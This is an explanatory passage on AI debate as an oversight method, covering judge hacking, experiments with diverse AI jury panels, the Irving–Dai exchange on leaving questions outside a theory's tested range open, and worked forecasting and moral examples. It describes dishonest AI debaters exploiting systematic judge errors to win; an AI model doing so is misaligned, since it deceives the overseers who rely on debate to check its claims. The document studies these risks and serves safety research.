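According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in 2026 that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model exploits such errors. If ten judges with different backgrounds hear the same debate and split evenly, the developer also has a reason to treat the question as open. Agreement is less informative, because the judges may all share the same bias.

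In Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of AI judges, majority votes in panels without diversity preserved an error that most members shared, and larger panels didn't help. When these judges conferred, those in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than those in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. In diverse panels, switches to the right answer were more common. The researchers consider these results preliminary, partly because members of the diverse panels differed in both underlying model and persona. The debaters also argued for fixed statements, so the experiments didn't test how a jury performs on the claims an adversary would choose, which Voudouris and colleagues think is crucial to know.

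### Where a theory has been tested

Geoffrey Irving's comparison with Newtonian physics, from the forum discussion of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, was part of a longer argument about which questions people should leave open. It goes roughly like this:

1. People have a theory that works in some conditions and fails in others.
2. A better theory exists, and the AI systems may know it, but debate can't get it across to people.
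3. People do know the conditions in which they have tested their own theory, such as the range of energies and distances.
4. It is easier to establish in a debate that a question lies outside that range than to establish what the better theory says.
5. People can therefore use their theory within its range and leave other questions open.

Suppose that in 1880 Alice and Bob are debating the momentum of a particle travelling at half the speed of light. Newton's laws give an answer about 13% too low. Alice can show the judge that this answer shouldn't be trusted without having to explain relativity. She can point out that the particle is moving more than 3,000 times as fast as Mercury, the fastest planet, and challenge Bob to name a test of Newton's laws at anything like that speed. If he can't, her claim that the question can't be settled stands, and the judge has learned not to rely on the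 Newtonian answer, even though finding the correct one was too hard.

This works because speed turned out to be one of the quantities that affect whether Newton's laws hold. Physicists who tracked only speed would have missed that the laws also fail inside atoms. To say that a question lies within a theory's tested range, people need some idea of what could make the theory fail.

Irving thinks philosophy is in a similar position to physics before relativity. People have found particular cases in which older theories of decision-making fail, and have proposed several replacements without agreeing on one. Dai doesn't think anyone can formally define when such theories hold. He pointed out that attempts to formalise philosophical problems have often looked good at first and turned out to be flawed, and he doubted that anyone could quickly become confident in a new formalisation.

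A list of cases where a principle fails doesn't show how far from those cases people need to stay. For example, the principle that we should choose whatever produces the most total welfare has plausible implications for which of two treatments a hospital should buy. Many people reject its implications when the choice is between a small, very happy population and an enormous one whose lives are barely worth living. A tax break that slightly increases family size falls somewhere in between, and philosophy has no measure, like speed in physics, of how close it is to the cases where the principle fails.

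Irving could answer that the boundary doesn't have to be exact. The judge could presume ignorance unless a debater shows that people have applied the principle to similar cases with acceptable results. This would avoid some mistakes but leave more questions open, which makes Dai's other worry, about how competitive the method would be, more serious. If people need advice mainly on questions outside the tested range, a developer whose system declines to answer may lose to one whose system answers anyway.

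Suppose a cautious developer leaves 40 questions open, and a rival answers them all and gets 24 right. If each correct answer gains one point and each mistake loses one, the rival gains 24 − 16 = 8 points. If each mistake loses ten points, the rival loses 136. Caution is therefore worthwhile when mistakes do enough harm, but that harm doesn't always fall on the developer who made the mistake. For example, if the question is whether a new model is safe to release, the rival may keep the profit from releasing it even though everyone shares the risk.

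Irving conceded much of this. He agreed that if success requires the better theory, for example because it gives a decisive advantage in a contest between AI systems, people who lack it will lose. He thought there was a chance of avoiding this worst case, though he wasn't confident in his overall picture. Studying debate alone can't settle that disagreement, because the answer depends on how much competition there is and which questions the outcome of that competition depends on.

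### A bill and a promise

Suppose Bob argues that nobody can tell whether a bill will pass by June. If 30 of the last 100 bills at the same stage became law, the judge should put the chance at about 30%, not 50%. Bob's claim then means that nobody has shown this bill to be unlike the others. Alice can refute it by finding a feature that was more common among the bills that passed than among those that failed. For example, if 40 of the 100 had public pledges of support from a majority of members, as this one does, and 24 of those 40 passed, the judge can check the count and has a good reason to move towards 60%.

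For forecasts like this, a developer can eventually detect even the failure that is hard to notice. After the votes, the developer can take the cases in which the judge rejected a claim of ignorance and compare the judge's Brier score on those cases with the score for always giving the base rate. If the judge did worse, debaters had been talking the judge into unjustified confidence.

The claim that a question cannot be settled is stronger when the question is how a policy will affect wages in thirty years. The forecast's time horizon matters here in the way that speed matters in the physics example. If Alice's 300 scored forecasts were all for less than a year ahead, Bob can show, without a theory of wages, that her record is little evidence of her accuracy on this one. But legislators still have to vote on the policy, and leaving it unsettled is also a decision with effects thirty years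 later.

In the dilemma about driving a brother home or delivering food, the woman should keep her promise if *k*, which measures how bad it is to break the promise leaving aside any resulting harm, is more than 5. A debater could argue that the judge's own views don't settle this. Suppose the judge has said that someone should keep a similar promise when breaking it would prevent a net harm of 4, but should break it to prevent a net harm of 7. Those answers only show that *k* is between 4 and 7. The opponent can refute the debater's argument by asking the judge about a case in between. If the judge says the promise should still be kept when breaking it would prevent a net harm of 5.5, then *k* is more than 5.

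If the judge can't answer, the claim stands. What this shows depends on what, if anything, makes a moral verdict right. If the right answer is what the judge would endorse after reflection, the judge might still find it with more thought. If there are moral facts, even a judge who answers every such case without hesitation may be wrong about them, so a precise value of *k* doesn't show that the question is settled. If the verdict is only a decision, the judge hasn't made one yet. The woman can't wait for this to be resolved, because the food has to go out that morning, but she could phone her brother and ask whether he would mind taking a taxi.
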